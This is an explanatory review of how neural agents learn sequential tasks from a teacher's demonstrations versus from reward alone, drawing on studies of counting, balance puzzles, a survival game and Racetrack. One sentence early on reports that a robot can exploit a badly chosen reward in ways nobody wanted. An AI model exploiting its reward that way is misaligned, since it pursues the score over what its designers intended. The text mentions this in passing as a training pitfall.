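# Learning from a teacher's demonstrations or from reward alone: what neural agents acquire in sequential tasks

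## Two ways to train an agent, by example and by reward

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for training a computer program to do tasks with many steps. In imitation learning, the program learns to act like a teacher, human or machine, that can already do the task. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward when things go well, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Engineers use both, often one after the other, to build game players, robot controllers and language models.

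A program of this kind is called an agent. It observes a situation, acts, and observes what follows. A sequential task takes many actions, and each action changes the situations the agent meets later. Driving across a town is a sequential task, unlike labelling a photograph. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability in every situation. In a neural agent, a network computes these probabilities, so training the agent means adjusting the network's weights.

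A demonstration is a record or a live display of a teacher doing the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the word only for records that include the teacher's actions. Other writers also use it for records of the situations alone, such as a video, from which the agent has to work out the actions. Reward needs no teacher, but somebody has to define it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that a robot can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways nobody wanted. Reward is sparse when it comes only on rare success, often at the end of the task. Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress.

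### What each method changes in the network

Behavioural cloning, the simplest imitation learning, turns the records into a prediction exercise: given the situation, predict the teacher's action. (For language models the same procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning.) Write sᵢ for a recorded situation, aᵢ for what the teacher did in it, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) for the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. Training looks for the weights that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

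L = − Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

When the network gives the teacher's action a probability of 1, that action adds nothing to the loss. At probability 1/2 it adds 0.69, and at 1/100 it adds 4.6. Training therefore makes the teacher's actions more likely, and since the probabilities must sum to one, the other actions become less likely, including those that would have worked just as well. The loss has no term for success, and the agent does not need to act while it trains. This is why Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis remark that an imitator is not, in general, supposed to outperform its expert. Small copying mistakes can also grow as they lead the agent into situations the teacher never showed, which researchers call compounding error.

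The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, starts from the agent's own attempts. The agent plays through the task with its current policy and collects a total reward R. Then it changes its weights θ by

θ ← θ + η · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where η sets the size of the step and ∇ stands for the direction in which a change of weights raises the log-probability fastest. These are the same log-probabilities as in cloning, but of actions the agent itself took, multiplied by how well the attempt went. If a teacher's successful run took the place of the agent's attempt, with R set to 1, the update would be a step of behavioural cloning.

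REINFORCE makes everything the agent did in a rewarded attempt more likely, including useless moves, so it takes many attempts for the useful ones to stand out. Gammelli and colleagues describe two refinements. The first credits an action only with reward that came after it. The second subtracts an average, called the baseline, so that results below it make the actions that led to them less likely. Neither refinement helps an agent that has never earned any reward, because its R and the baseline are both zero and the weights don't change.

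### A corridor with one right path

An agent might have to cross a corridor of ten steps, choosing at each step among four actions, only one of which is right. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 at the far end. An untrained agent that picks at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. It learns nothing from reward until its first success, and about 37% of such agents would still not have succeeded after 1,048,576 attempts. One demonstration contains all ten right actions, which gives an agent trained by imitation ten state-action pairs to fit.

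Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, ran a version of this with two actions per step. Reinforcement learning alone needed on the order of 2^N steps for a walk of length N. They then took starting points from a recorded demonstration, without training the agent to copy its actions. The agent first started near the end of the recording, and once it succeeded from there, they moved its starting point back. In the four-action corridor, an agent in the last cell finds the right action in four tries on average, then repeats this from each earlier cell in turn. If one success were enough to fix each action, the whole corridor would take forty attempts on average. Real training needs more than one success per cell, and in their experiment the number of steps grew with the square of N.

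The agent could also manage without a teacher if it received a small reward for every right step. It would again find each action in about four tries, this time starting from the first step, so forty attempts would be enough. The gap between a million attempts and forty therefore comes from the sparse reward as much as from the missing demonstration. A study that compares an agent given demonstrations with one given only a sparse reward measures both effects at once.

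Theorists have quantified the gap for specific families of tasks. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) constructs tasks on which any reinforcement learner needs exponentially many attempts, while a learner shown one expert run without the expert's actions needs a number proportional to the task's length. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) derive savings that can also be exponential for a learner that can consult an expert during training.

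It is less clear how many ordinary tasks resemble the corridor. Whitehead (1991) analysed a class of search problems and found that unaided search time grows exponentially with the greatest distance from the goal if a random action more often leads away from the goal than towards it, but only linearly if the odds are even. Whitehead thought exponential growth was common, since someone who fits engine parts together at random mostly makes things worse. However, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that access to an expert cannot improve a learner's statistical guarantees when the expert's policy is outside the set of policies the learner can choose from.

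### A fork with two good routes

The corridor has one solution, but most tasks have several. At a fork with four doors, for example, doors A and B both lead to the goal by routes of equal length, and the other two lead nowhere.

A clone of a teacher who always takes A will take A, because the loss is smallest when A has probability 1. If one teacher takes A and another takes B, with equally many records of each, the loss is smallest when each route has probability one half, so the clone takes each route as often as its teachers did. This requires a policy that outputs probabilities. A network that outputs a single steering angle and trains on squared error minimizes its loss by averaging left and right, so it drives into the wall between the doors.

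Cloning can also make an agent's behaviour less varied than the demonstrations it learned from. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and sampled 100 answers per test question throughout training. Accuracy on a single try kept rising, while the answers to each question converged towards one line of reasoning.

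When the agent is trained by reward instead, its expected reward at the fork is π(A) + π(B). Every policy that avoids the dead ends scores 1, whether it always takes A, always takes B or tosses a coin between them. Even so, the agent usually comes to favor one of the two doors, and a single update shows why. If an agent that starts at 25% for each door tries A and receives its reward, REINFORCE, in the form Dang and colleagues write out, raises the raw score behind A by η(1 − 0.25) and lowers each other score by η × 0.25. With η = 1, a large step chosen to make the effect visible, A goes from 25% to 48%. B and the dead ends each drop to 17%, even though B is as good as A and the agent never tried it.

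If q is the chance that the agent picks a dead end, each update widens the gap between the scores of A and B by η · q · (π(A) − π(B)) on average, so the leading route keeps gaining as long as the agent sometimes fails. Once the agent never fails, the average change is zero, and the split between A and B drifts at random with nothing to pull it back to even. Dang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE with small steps ends on a single option when several options are equally good and one is bad.

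Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, observed this in a toy problem with twenty possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained with GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that scores each attempt against the average of its batch. From an even start, one correct output came to dominate in each of five runs, but chance determined which. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two in one run each. When one output started with 41% of the probability on correct outputs, against 32% and 27% for the others, it dominated in all five runs. Five runs from each start on a one-step problem are limited evidence, but the results agree with the algebra. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same feedback in training image generators.

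A route the agent has nearly stopped taking is hard to recover, because the agent learns only from what it tries. With eight attempts per update, a route taken 1% of the time appears in about one batch in thirteen. A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy. Dang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE with this penalty keeps the good options in the same proportions to one another as at the start. This prevents the collapse, but an agent that starts as a clone of a route-A teacher keeps favouring A. Lochab and colleagues instead penalised an uneven split among right answers, and in their toy problem the agent kept producing all three right answers with almost no loss of correctness.

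So both kinds of training can end on one solution strategy, a distinct way of completing a task, such as a route, an order or an algorithm. They differ in what determines that strategy and whether the agent can leave it. The clone learns its teacher's route and would keep to it even if B were half as long, because its loss doesn't depend on route length. The agent trained by reward settles on whichever route its starting point and early luck led it to. It could switch to B if B gave more reward, provided it still tried B often enough to find out.

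### Three uses of a teacher

"Learning from demonstrations" covers at least three arrangements, and results from one are often used as evidence about another. In plain copying, the agent learns to reproduce the teacher's actions without using reward.

In a mixed arrangement, the agent still learns from reward, and the teacher's demonstrations help it find that reward. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) adds a copying term to the training of robot controllers and fades it out once the agent's policy is better than the demonstrations. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), a survey, lists methods that take only starting positions from the demonstrations, so that an agent learning a backflip can begin in mid-air. Agents trained in these ways can outperform their teachers. In a simulated baseball task in *Making Efficient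 Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), no agent had earned any reward in tests after half a billion steps, but the five trained with human demonstrations already performed parts of the human routine. After four billion steps, three of the five earned reward almost every time, and they later became more efficient than the people.

In the last arrangement, the teacher is present in the agent's world during the task. In *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier have a learner observe a mentor with similar abilities and infer what its own actions would do in places it has not visited. Whitehead showed that watching others can cut search time from exponential to at most linear in the number of situations. However, an agent that watches may only be following the teacher, so it must be tested without the teacher to determine whether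 it has learned the task. Whitehead also analysed a critic who rewards good moves immediately but demonstrates nothing. Both this kind of help and demonstrations are forms of social scaffolding, which covers anything a teacher does to make a task learnable.

### Three questions and a fair comparison

Any experiment of this kind raises three questions: how much experience the agent needed to learn, counted in steps, episodes or examples (its sample efficiency); whether it kept to the teacher's solution strategy; and how well it performed in situations unlike its training (its generalisation). Comparing agents on these questions reveals the effect of teaching only if the agents differ in little besides how they were taught.

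In their main experiment, Salimans and Chen trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They moved the agent's starting point backwards through one recorded game. The agent scored 74,500, against the demonstration's 71,500. It also left the demonstrator's route, collecting extra diamonds and at one point using a key that reappears after a while, a feature its trainers had not known about. This shows that a demonstration can get an agent started without tying it to the teacher's route. The best earlier score, from an agent that learned from YouTube videos, was 41,098, but the methods cannot be ranked from these scores because the agents differed in other ways. The new agent could restart from any point of the recorded game, which the imitation methods did not require, and its network was much larger than was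 usual for Atari games. Its training also took about 50 billion frames on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, too much computation to repeat, so the variation between runs is unknown.

A fair comparison of the two methods uses the same network, reward, observations, amount of computation and any ability to restart mid-task. The starting weights matter as much. Reinforcement alone means no demonstrations at any stage, including pretraining, so a language model trained on human text does not qualify, even if its last stage of training used only reward.

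A comparison of the two methods should also count the effort of producing the demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstration without Demonstrations* (2021), whose method finds its own demonstrations by search, includes the search steps in the learner's total and reports results over ten random seeds. Human demonstrations are harder to account for, since an hour of a person's time and an hour of simulation have no common unit. Gammelli and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where the agent can practice easily, as in a good simulator.

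Finally, the agents have to be tested in the same way, because small details of a test can affect scores more than the choice of method does. When Salimans and Chen made their agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000.

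## Counting objects with a teacher or with reward alone

Counting a few objects is about the smallest sequential task on which researchers have tried both kinds of training. It takes roughly one action per object, and anyone can check the result. It also has many correct solutions, since five objects can be counted in 120 orders. Developmental psychologists use two versions with children. In "how many", a child counts the objects shown. In "give N", which usually comes later, the child hands over a requested number of objects. Children tend to learn to give one object, then two, then three, and around five many start to succeed with every number they can recite. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a sudden insight or several skills coming together.

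In 1978 Gelman and Gallistel set out principles that correct counting must satisfy. Each object gets exactly one number word, the words follow a fixed sequence, and the last word gives the size of the set. The objects can be counted in any order. A teacher who demonstrates counting has to choose an order, but a reward can be the same for every order. Counting is therefore a simple task for studying whether learners stick to their teacher's way of doing a task.

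### Extra help for an agent that learns from reward

James McClelland of Stanford University co-wrote three of the four main studies. In the earliest, a 2016 poster titled *Teaching a neural network to count*, Lu and McClelland trained a one-layer network on one part of counting, touching every object exactly once. The objects lay in a row to the right of the agent's starting point, and the agent saw only part of its surroundings at a time. At each step it moved a combined eye and hand. To succeed, it had to touch each object once, in order, and then touch "done", all within 100 steps.

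The agent learned by Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. Write Q(s, a) for the estimate for action a in situation s. Each step brings a reward r, possibly zero, and leads to a new situation s′. The estimate then moves towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the step, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end, the first success raises only the estimate for the last action, "done". The next success raises the estimate for the touch before it, because that touch now leads to a situation where an action has a higher estimate. With five objects, if the agent makes its updates in the order of its actions, the estimate for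 the first touch rises only on the sixth success.

Lu and McClelland gave a final reward for every successful trial. They compared this reward alone with adding either or both of two kinds of social scaffolding. The first was an intermediate reward, half the size of the final one, for touching the correct next object. The second was a demonstration, in which they forced the agent through the most efficient sequence of actions on every second trial and gave it the corresponding reward. Unlike in cloning, the network never trained to predict what a teacher would do. It updated its reward estimates as usual, but from actions that someone else had picked. Q-learning allows this because its rule needs only an action and its consequences.

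Both kinds of help made learning easier, and a rough calculation shows why an agent would struggle without them. Suppose an untrained agent faces five objects and at each step touches one of them or "done" with equal probability. It completes the one correct sequence of six actions about once in 46,656 attempts (6⁶). An intermediate reward comes much sooner, because the first touch is right one time in six. If the agent could touch the objects in any order, 120 sequences would be correct, and it would succeed by chance about once in 389 attempts. The real agent could also touch empty space, which used up time but did not count as an error.

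Much of the difficulty that scaffolding relieved therefore came from the fixed order, which the principles of counting do not require. Lu and McClelland scored touching a later object before an earlier one as an error, a "skip", for every agent. Their experiment can't show whether demonstrations make a learner stick to the teacher's order, because an agent with no demonstrations had to learn the same order. Its strength is that the network, the task and the final reward stayed the same while the help changed. The results are learning curves on a poster, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

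### Copying a teacher who counts

In *Can a Recurrent Neural Network Learn to Count Things?*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2018), working with McClelland, trained a network without reward. The network received a picture of one to fifteen small squares in a row. At each step it pointed to a location, which also moved its gaze there, and produced a number word or "done". It used two LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from one step to the next, one for pointing and the other for words.

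Guided trials alternated with monitored trials. On a guided trial, the network predicted the teacher's next point and word while the teacher's pointing controlled where it looked. On a monitored trial, the network's own pointing controlled where it looked. Fang and colleagues describe the monitored trials as performance with feedback, but these were also supervised learning, because the feedback was the correct point and word at every step rather than a score. Unlike plain copying, monitored trials also let the network learn from its own pointing errors. When it points slightly off target, it sees the row from a place where the teacher never looked and learns the right next step from there.

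The teacher always pointed to the squares from left to right, and the scoring required the same order. Each point had to land within three pixels of the next square in the row. A network that counted correctly from right to left would have failed every display with more than one square.

All nine networks learned to count from one to nine, and by about 30,000 training trials they had stopped making errors in tests of 500 displays per number. Three learned only to count, three learned counting, touching and reciting at the same time, and three learned touching alone to a strict standard before starting all three tasks. The networks that touched first learned to count much faster than the others. Their average highest count reached six after 1,000 counting trials, and all three had perfect counting scores by 5,500. The frequency of displays with N squares was proportional to 1/N², so 5,500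 trials include only about 43 displays of nine squares. These trial counts exclude the earlier touching lessons, because Fang and colleagues reset the counter to zero after them, so the real saving in training trials is smaller than the counts alone would imply.

Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad (2020), in *A Computational Model of Learning to Count in a Multimodal, Interactive Environment*, also trained an agent by copying but scored it less strictly. The agent moved a hand around a four-by-four grid. It could touch, pick up and release objects, and use the words "one" to "nine" and "stop". It learned to count the objects on the grid, count flashes, recite up to N, and do a version of the give-N task.

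The teacher was a short program that always went to the nearest uncounted object and chose at random when several were equally near. During training the teacher acted on the grid and the network learned to predict its actions. This is behavioural cloning, although with squared error as the loss. In the tests the agent acted on its own, and Sabathiel and colleagues scored it on the counting principles. It had to match words to objects one to one and give the words in the right order, but it could count the objects in any order.

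The agent was thus trained to copy the teacher's order but not scored on it, so it could depart from that order without losing marks. Sabathiel and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Judging by the loss, the agent would probably follow the nearest-object rule but lose the teacher's variety at ties. Suppose one object lies two cells to the left of the hand and another two cells to the right. The teacher goes each way half the time, so the agent's outputs for "left" and "right" both end up near 0.5. In tests the agent takes the action with the larger output, however small the difference, so it goes the same way whenever that exact situation comes up.

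When networks were trained separately on each task, at least four of five reached perfect scores. Practising part of the task first also helped here. Networks trained from scratch took an average of 5,390 rounds, with eight demonstrations per round, to learn to count all the objects. Those that had already learned to recite took 1,963 rounds, and those that had already learned to touch every object once took 1,207. The last two averages seem to leave out the time spent on the first lesson, so they too overstate the benefit.

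The network also learned, without being shown, to keep track of which objects it had counted. It has to remember this because counted objects stay on the grid. Sabathiel and colleagues plotted the activity of the network's five memory cells, each of which has units for the positions on the grid. In one cell, all units were off at the start of a trial. The unit at the hand's position came on and went off again as the hand moved away, but when the agent counted an object, the unit at that object's position stayed on until the end of the trial. Together with the picture of the grid, this activity is enough to work out which objects still have to be counted.

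The demonstrations contained only movements and words, but the teacher's next move depended on which objects it had already counted. The network couldn't predict that move without keeping track of those objects, so learning to copy the teacher also taught it to keep a record of them. The choice of teacher probably mattered, because if the teacher had swept the grid row by row, the position of the hand would have shown which objects had been counted, and the network might never have needed a separate memory.

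*Emerging Representations for Counting in a Neural Network Agent*, a companion study by the same researchers, Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad, trained one slightly larger network on all four tasks together. After 15,000 rounds, it had perfect scores for every number from one to nine. Some of its units signalled whether there was something to count, regardless of whether it was an object, a flash or an item the agent had just moved. Learning by copying had therefore not given the network a separate routine for each task.

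### Giving the right number for a reward

Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, trained an agent on the give-N task with reward instead of a teacher. They chose reward because the task has many correct solutions and because adults praise children for getting it right. The display was a row of 40 positions, each empty or holding an object. The agent received a number N from 1 to 10, picked positions one at a time, and then chose "done".

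The agent lost no points for picking an object, which then disappeared from the display, and lost one point for picking an empty position. On "done", it earned five points for exactly N objects and otherwise lost one point for each object too many or too few. An agent that gave seven objects when asked for five therefore lost two points. The order of picking did not affect the reward or the test score. Because picked objects disappeared, the display showed what the agent had taken, whereas Sabathiel's network had to keep this in memory.

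| Study | What the agent learned from | Order in training | Order in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and McClelland | Reward, with or without partial rewards and forced demonstrations | Fixed | Fixed |
| Fang and colleagues | The correct point and word at every step | Left to right | Left to right |
| Sabathiel and colleagues | A teacher's actions | Nearest object first | Any |
| Dulberg and colleagues | Rewards and penalties | Any | Any |

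Dulberg and colleagues used REINFORCE to train 30 networks of each of four designs, with 500,000 episodes per network. All four designs received their numbers from the same counter, a small network that had already learned the sequence from 1 to 15. At every step, the counter produced the pattern of activity that represented the next number, much as a child recites numbers while picking objects. The designs differed in how they used these patterns.

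The first was a plain LSTM, which received the current pattern and the display. The second was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which received the whole history of both. The third was an LSTM with an external memory, based on the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN. The network stores each number pattern in one column of this memory as it arrives, beginning with the requested number, and stores a label it generates, called a key, in a second column. At every step, the memory compares the current number with the stored ones and returns the keys of the closest matches. When the count reaches the requested number, the memory returns the key stored with the request, and the network can learn to treat that key as the signal to stop. The last design was an LSTM without the memory, which received only the display and a single score for the similarity between the current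 and requested numbers.

All 30 ESBN networks and all 30 similarity networks reached 66% accuracy on every number from one to ten at some point in training. 25 of the 30 LSTMs did too, but only 3 of the 30 transformers did. The ESBN and similarity networks needed around 100,000 episodes, while the LSTMs and transformers needed about 450,000. Only the ESBN showed a learning pattern like children's. It had a turning point at a little over four and learned further numbers much faster after that.

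The agents then received requests for 11 to 15 objects, which none of them had seen in training. The ESBN succeeded on many of these requests, and the similarity network did better. The LSTM and the transformer failed.

### Does reward alone generalise better?

These studies could be read as showing that reward works better than a teacher. The agents that copied a teacher counted up to nine, while an agent trained by reward generalized beyond its training. Dulberg and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier networks that imitated one specific way of solving the task, and mention that agents trained by imitation in a simulated 3D room struggled most with counting. A learner that copies a teacher's examples might well learn something narrower than one that has to find its own method.

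Their own control conditions count against this reading. The LSTM and the transformer got the same rewards, penalties and practice as the ESBN, and neither extrapolated. If learning from reward were enough to produce a general procedure, at least the 25 LSTMs that learned the numbers up to ten should have shown some sign of it. Success depended on whether the network had a built-in way to compare the current count with the request. The rule "stop when they match" is the same for thirteen as for three, but a network without that comparison has to learn from examples which patterns go together, and examples up to ten contain nothing about the pattern for thirteen.

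The same design also generalises when it is trained on labelled answers, without any reward. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced the ESBN and trained it this way. The tasks used images of 100 characters, and the networks had to learn rules such as whether two images are the same. In the hardest version of that task, training used only two of the characters and the test used the other 98. Averaged over ten networks, the ESBN scored at least 95% on all four tasks, including the hardest versions. An LSTM, a transformer and several other designs failed the hardest versions. Webb and colleagues gave every network the same method of rescaling its inputs, which improved nearly all of them, so the external memory was not the only thing that helped.

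An external memory is not sufficient either. In *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), an ESBN generalised perfectly to new items, while a Neural Turing Machine, which read from its memory in the same way but kept everything in a single store, did only slightly better than an LSTM. In the counting study, a bare similarity score outperformed the full memory. So it was the comparison that helped, and the ESBN's two-column memory is a general-purpose way of supplying it. Dulberg and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity network was given the answer to the hardest part of the task as an input, and they treat it as a way to understand the ESBN rather than as a rival.

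The agent also had more than reward to learn from. It saw no demonstrations of giving objects, but its counter had learned from correct answers what comes after each number, up to 15. The test asked the agent to give 11 to 15 objects for the first time, but the counter already had patterns for those numbers. Before the give-N task, the agent spent 50,000 episodes learning to pick objects and avoid empty positions. It then began with requests for a single object and moved on to larger numbers as its accuracy rose. Dulberg and colleagues say that networks could also learn all the parts at once, so this curriculum may not have been essential. The agent did need the counter, because without number patterns for 11 to 15 it would have had nothing to compare with the request.

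The reward was not sparse, either, because even a failed agent's score reflected the size of its error. It lost one point for giving nine objects instead of ten, and seven for giving three. Success by luck was also common. With 20 objects on display and no limit on the length of the episode, an untrained agent that picks positions or "done" at random would give exactly the requested number in one episode out of 21 on average, whether the request was for two objects or ten. Its picks of empty positions lose points but change nothing, so they can be ignored. The order in which it would get to the 20 objects and "done" is then a random shuffle of 21 items, and "done" is equally likely to come at any place in it. Success by luck would be much rarer in a long corridor with one right path, or even with the fixed order that Lu and McClelland required.

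Nobody tested the teacher-trained networks outside their training range. Fang and colleagues trained on displays of up to fifteen squares and tested on up to nine. Sabathiel and colleagues trained and tested on one to nine objects, and their agent had no word for ten. These results don't show whether copying a teacher prevents extrapolation.

A direct test would train Dulberg's four designs to copy a teacher on the same 40-position display, with the same counter, and then ask for 11 to 15 objects. The teacher's order of picking would probably matter little, because a clone of a teacher who always takes the leftmost object can keep doing so for any number of objects. The hard part is knowing when to stop. The ESBN generalised from labelled answers in Webb's experiments, so it would be surprising if it failed here only because a teacher supplied the stopping signal.

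Speed can't be compared across the studies either, because the tasks and the standards for success differed. Sabathiel's networks learned give N in 1,692 rounds on average, or about 13,500 demonstrations, while Dulberg's ESBN took some 100,000 rewarded episodes. But Sabathiel's agent moved objects from an endless supply in one corner of a small grid to another corner, while Dulberg's had to find them among 40 positions that changed every time.

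Similar caution applies to later work on arithmetic. *Learning to solve arithmetic problems with a virtual abacus* (2023) describes reinforcement learners that add and subtract with an error rate below 1%, even on numbers much longer than those in training. An abacus stores the partial result outside the agent and reduces a long sum to the same few moves, repeated column by column. The abacus may therefore account for much of the generalisation, whether an agent learns from a teacher or from reward alone.

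### A robot arm that visits each ball

*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) has the same problem of separating what a network learns from how it is built. The researchers recorded a robot arm with a camera on its wrist as it moved to between one and ten balls in turn. They trained an LSTM on the images and joint positions to predict joint positions along the way and give the number of balls at the end. The arm followed a programmed path, and the training used correct answers and no reward, so the study compares two sources of information rather than a teacher with a reward.

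With only 94 training sequences, a tenth of the data, the network reached 96.8% accuracy, while a network that received images alone reached 60.6%. The visual part of both networks had first trained on a large collection of photographs. Without that pretraining, they scored 90.1% and 75.4%, so it helped the first network and hurt the second. With all the data, the gap nearly closed, with scores of 100% and 97.6%.

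Shangguan and colleagues then shuffled the joint positions across recordings, so that the network had to predict positions from a different recording. The pretrained version's accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6%. They conclude that movement helps because predicting it constrains what the network learns, even when the predictions can't be right.

A simpler explanation is that the LSTM may have counted its own steps, without using what the images showed. Every recording contained one image per ball, so a recording of seven balls was seven steps long. Neither of the image-only networks could count steps, because one saw only the last image and the other averaged the images together, which discards how many there were. The LSTM's internal activity moved around a circle by about 30 degrees per ball, which is also how a network might count steps. To separate the explanations, the experiment would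 need an LSTM that saw the images in sequence but had no joint positions to read or predict.

Studies of imitation could still borrow the idea of the shuffled condition. When a network learns faster with a teacher's actions as an extra target, the cause could be what the actions show or merely having another target to fit. Training a second network on demonstrations from the wrong trials would help distinguish these explanations. Fang and colleagues, for instance, did not run this control in their study, where pointing lessons sped up counting. The content of those lessons probably mattered, since pointing determined what the network saw next.

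### Changing the teaching and keeping the task

Two smaller lines of work varied the teaching more directly, on tasks other than counting. In *Learning by Imitation, Reinforcement and Verbal Rules in Problem Solving Tasks*, Dandurand, Bowen and Shultz (2004) first gave 63 university students a puzzle with twelve balls, one of them slightly heavier or lighter than the rest. The students had to find the odd ball with three weighings on a balance scale. One group watched five successful demonstrations, another read instructions for ten minutes, and the third learned only whether each of its answers was right. All three groups had half an hour to work through different cases.

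The students who had seen demonstrations answered 76% of the cases correctly, those with instructions 71%, and those with right-or-wrong feedback 59%. Five people in the demonstration group, two in the instruction group and none in the feedback group answered every case correctly. The demonstration and instruction groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but both did better than the feedback group.

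The opening moves show what each group had learned. There are 24 possibilities at the start, since any of the twelve balls can be heavy or light. Each weighing has three outcomes, so the last two weighings can distinguish at most nine possibilities, and a good opening must leave no more than nine whatever its outcome. Weighing four balls against four always leaves eight, but weighing six against six always leaves twelve, so a person who starts with six against six can be right at most three times in four.

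The demonstrations all began with four against four, and the students who watched them used that opening in every early trial and 99% of late ones. In the feedback group, its use rose from about 32% of early trials to 62% of late ones. Some of these students kept using three against three or six against six to the end. Dandurand and colleagues think they got stuck because a poor opening still leads to a fair number of right answers, which are rewarded. Copying the teacher's opening had no drawback in this puzzle, because no other opening with equal numbers on each side can always work.

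The groups also differed in how much information they received, since five worked solutions contain far more than a series of right-or-wrong verdicts. Dandurand and colleagues tried to match the content of the instructions to that of the demonstrations, and these two groups performed similarly. This suggests that the amount of information mattered more than whether it came as an example or as a rule. However, about 17% of the instruction group's first weighings put three balls against three, apparently because some students misread "use 1/3 of the balls on each side".

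Dandurand, Shultz and Rivest (2007) then found, in *Complex problem solving with reinforcement learning*, that a network could learn the puzzle from reward alone, but only with a lot of training. Given as much practice as people, it was less accurate. The researchers suggest that people reward themselves for partial progress, such as narrowing down the possible answers. If so, people provide some of their own scaffolding, much like the intermediate rewards in Lu and McClelland's experiment.

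Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Connectionist models of reinforcement, imitation and instruction*, modelled all three groups. The reward learner used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates with the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. The imitator trained on the demonstrated solutions by supervised learning, and the third model had the instructions built into its network. As with the students, the reward learner was the least accurate and used simpler solution steps. The models show that the human pattern can arise in networks, but they do not isolate the teaching as its cause, because each kind of teaching came with its own learning method, and instruction also came with its own kind of network.

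The other experiment kept the learning rule the same and changed only the share of expert experience. In *Informational Trade-offs of Learning from Expert Demonstration* (2022), Gelpi, Tang and Cunningham built a survival game on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent had to find food at two bushes and sometimes avoid a wolf, and every action used energy. The agent received a reward for eating and for surviving 50 turns, and a penalty for starving or being caught.

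Each agent trained for 200,000 games by Q-learning, using an LSTM to estimate the values. It learned from a store of recorded games. Depending on the condition, none, 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of these games came from a trained expert, and the rest were the agent's own.

Averaged over five training runs, the agents with 25% expert games survived longest, 1.08 standard deviations longer than the group with 100% and 1.40 longer than the group with none. All the mixtures did better than either of those two groups. Expert games also helped early in training, when every group that had them soon survived longer than the best average reached by the agents that learned by themselves. This comparison doesn't count the games that the expert needed for its own training.

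Agents trained only on expert games learned to avoid the wolf very well, but they didn't reliably eat. Their survival levelled off at about 15 turns. Agents started each test with 15 units of energy, so an agent that never ate would last 15 turns if each action used one unit. Agents that played some of their own games got caught by the wolf more often, but they learned to eat and lived longer overall.

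Gelpi and colleagues describe this as a drawback of relying too heavily on an expert. The learning rule suggests a more specific explanation, which they did not test. Q-learning adjusts its estimate for an action when that action appears in the recorded games. If the expert never wanders away from a bush while hungry, the learner's estimate for doing so is whatever the network produces, which may be too high. An agent that plays its own games will act on the mistake, go hungry and correct the estimate, but one that sees only the expert's games cannot. The poor result at 100% is therefore weak evidence about behavioural cloning, which does not use such estimates and would have made the expert's actions, including eating, more likely.

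## How copying a perfect teacher fails on racetracks and at closed doors

The expert in the survival game was a trained network, which may have made mistakes. On a small racetrack, a search program can work out the fastest drive exactly, so learners can copy a teacher that makes no mistakes. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) compared such learners with one trained by reward, which reached the goal most often.

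### Racing against a perfect driver

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game. A car drives across a grid map with walls, from a start line to a goal line. At every step the driver changes the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1 each, giving nine possible actions. The car then moves in a straight line at its new velocity and crashes if that line meets a wall. A car travelling at five cells per step needs five steps and ten cells to stop, so a crash can become unavoidable well before it happens. In the wet-road version, the chosen acceleration fails one time in ten and the car keeps its old velocity.

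The teacher was a version of A*, an algorithm that searches for shortest paths. From any position and velocity, it found the first action of one of the quickest drives to the goal, assuming that every acceleration would work. Some learners were plain clones, trained on about 100,000 situations labelled with the teacher's action. Gros and colleagues tried six ways of collecting these situations. Some recorded whole drives, and others put the car at random places and speeds so that clones could also learn how to act in situations the teacher would never have reached.

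Another group of learners used DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the best action. After training on one of the six data sets, they received another 100,000 of these labels. The last kind of learner was a deep Q-network. Its reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for crashing and 0 otherwise, and a discount of 0.99 per step made reaching the goal sooner worth more. All the neural learners had two hidden layers of 64 units and the same 15 inputs, including position, velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions.

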